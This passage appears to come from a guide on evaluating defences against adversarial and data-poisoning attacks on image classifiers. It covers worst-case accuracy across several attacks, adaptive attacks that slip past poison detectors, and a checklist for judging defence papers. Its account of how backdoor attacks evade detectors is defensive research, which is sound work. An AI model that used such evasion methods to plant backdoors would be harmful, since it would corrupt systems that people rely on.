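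When testers run several attacks on altered inputs, they should also count an image as safe only if it withstands all of them. Let $c(a, x_i)$ be 1 if the model classifies image $x_i$ correctly under attack $a$, and 0 if it does not. Accuracy over $n$ images is then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_a c(a, x_i).$$

Suppose two attacks each make a classifier mislabel 40 of 100 images, with no image in common. Accuracy is 60% under either attack alone, but only 20% against an attacker who can choose between them for each image.

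Attackers have used the same approach against poison detectors. Li and colleagues note that adaptive attacks have repeatedly reduced the differences that detectors look for without becoming less successful. They suggest looking instead for properties that an attacker cannot remove without weakening the attack.

*TED-LaST* (2025) tests its detector against existing adaptive attacks and stronger versions that the detector's designers developed. Precision was above 90% and the F1 score was above 85% in every case. A detector with exactly those scores would miss about 19% of the poisoned samples, which might be enough to create a backdoor. An independent team might also find an attack that the designers did not think of.

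### A checklist for reading a defence paper

A missing item does not prove that a defence fails, but the defender should fill the gap with a test before relying on it.

| What to look for | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| A statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change | The defence works only if the attacker does not know about it |
| Attack success on an undefended model trained the same way | The attack was already weak, or the undefended model had different training |
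| Clean accuracy with no poison in the data | Figures only for poisoned data |
| Attack success and clean accuracy for the same runs | One figure without the other |
| A simple patch, a hidden trigger and a clean-label attack | Several versions of one kind of trigger |
| Low and high poisoning rates, with numbers of images and shares of the attacked class | A single overall percentage |
| A large dataset, unequal classes and different network designs | Only MNIST or CIFAR-10, or only ResNets |
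| The same effort to adjust every defence in the comparison | Default settings for rivals and adjusted ones for the new method |
| Repeated runs, with the spread of results | One run, or only the best one |
| Running time, memory and failed runs | Gaps in the tables without an explanation |
| An adaptive attack on the final version, which also works when there is no defence | An attack borrowed from an earlier paper, or one that never worked |
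| Results with parts of the defence removed | A complicated method tested only as a whole |
| Public code and tests by other researchers | Only the designers' own results |
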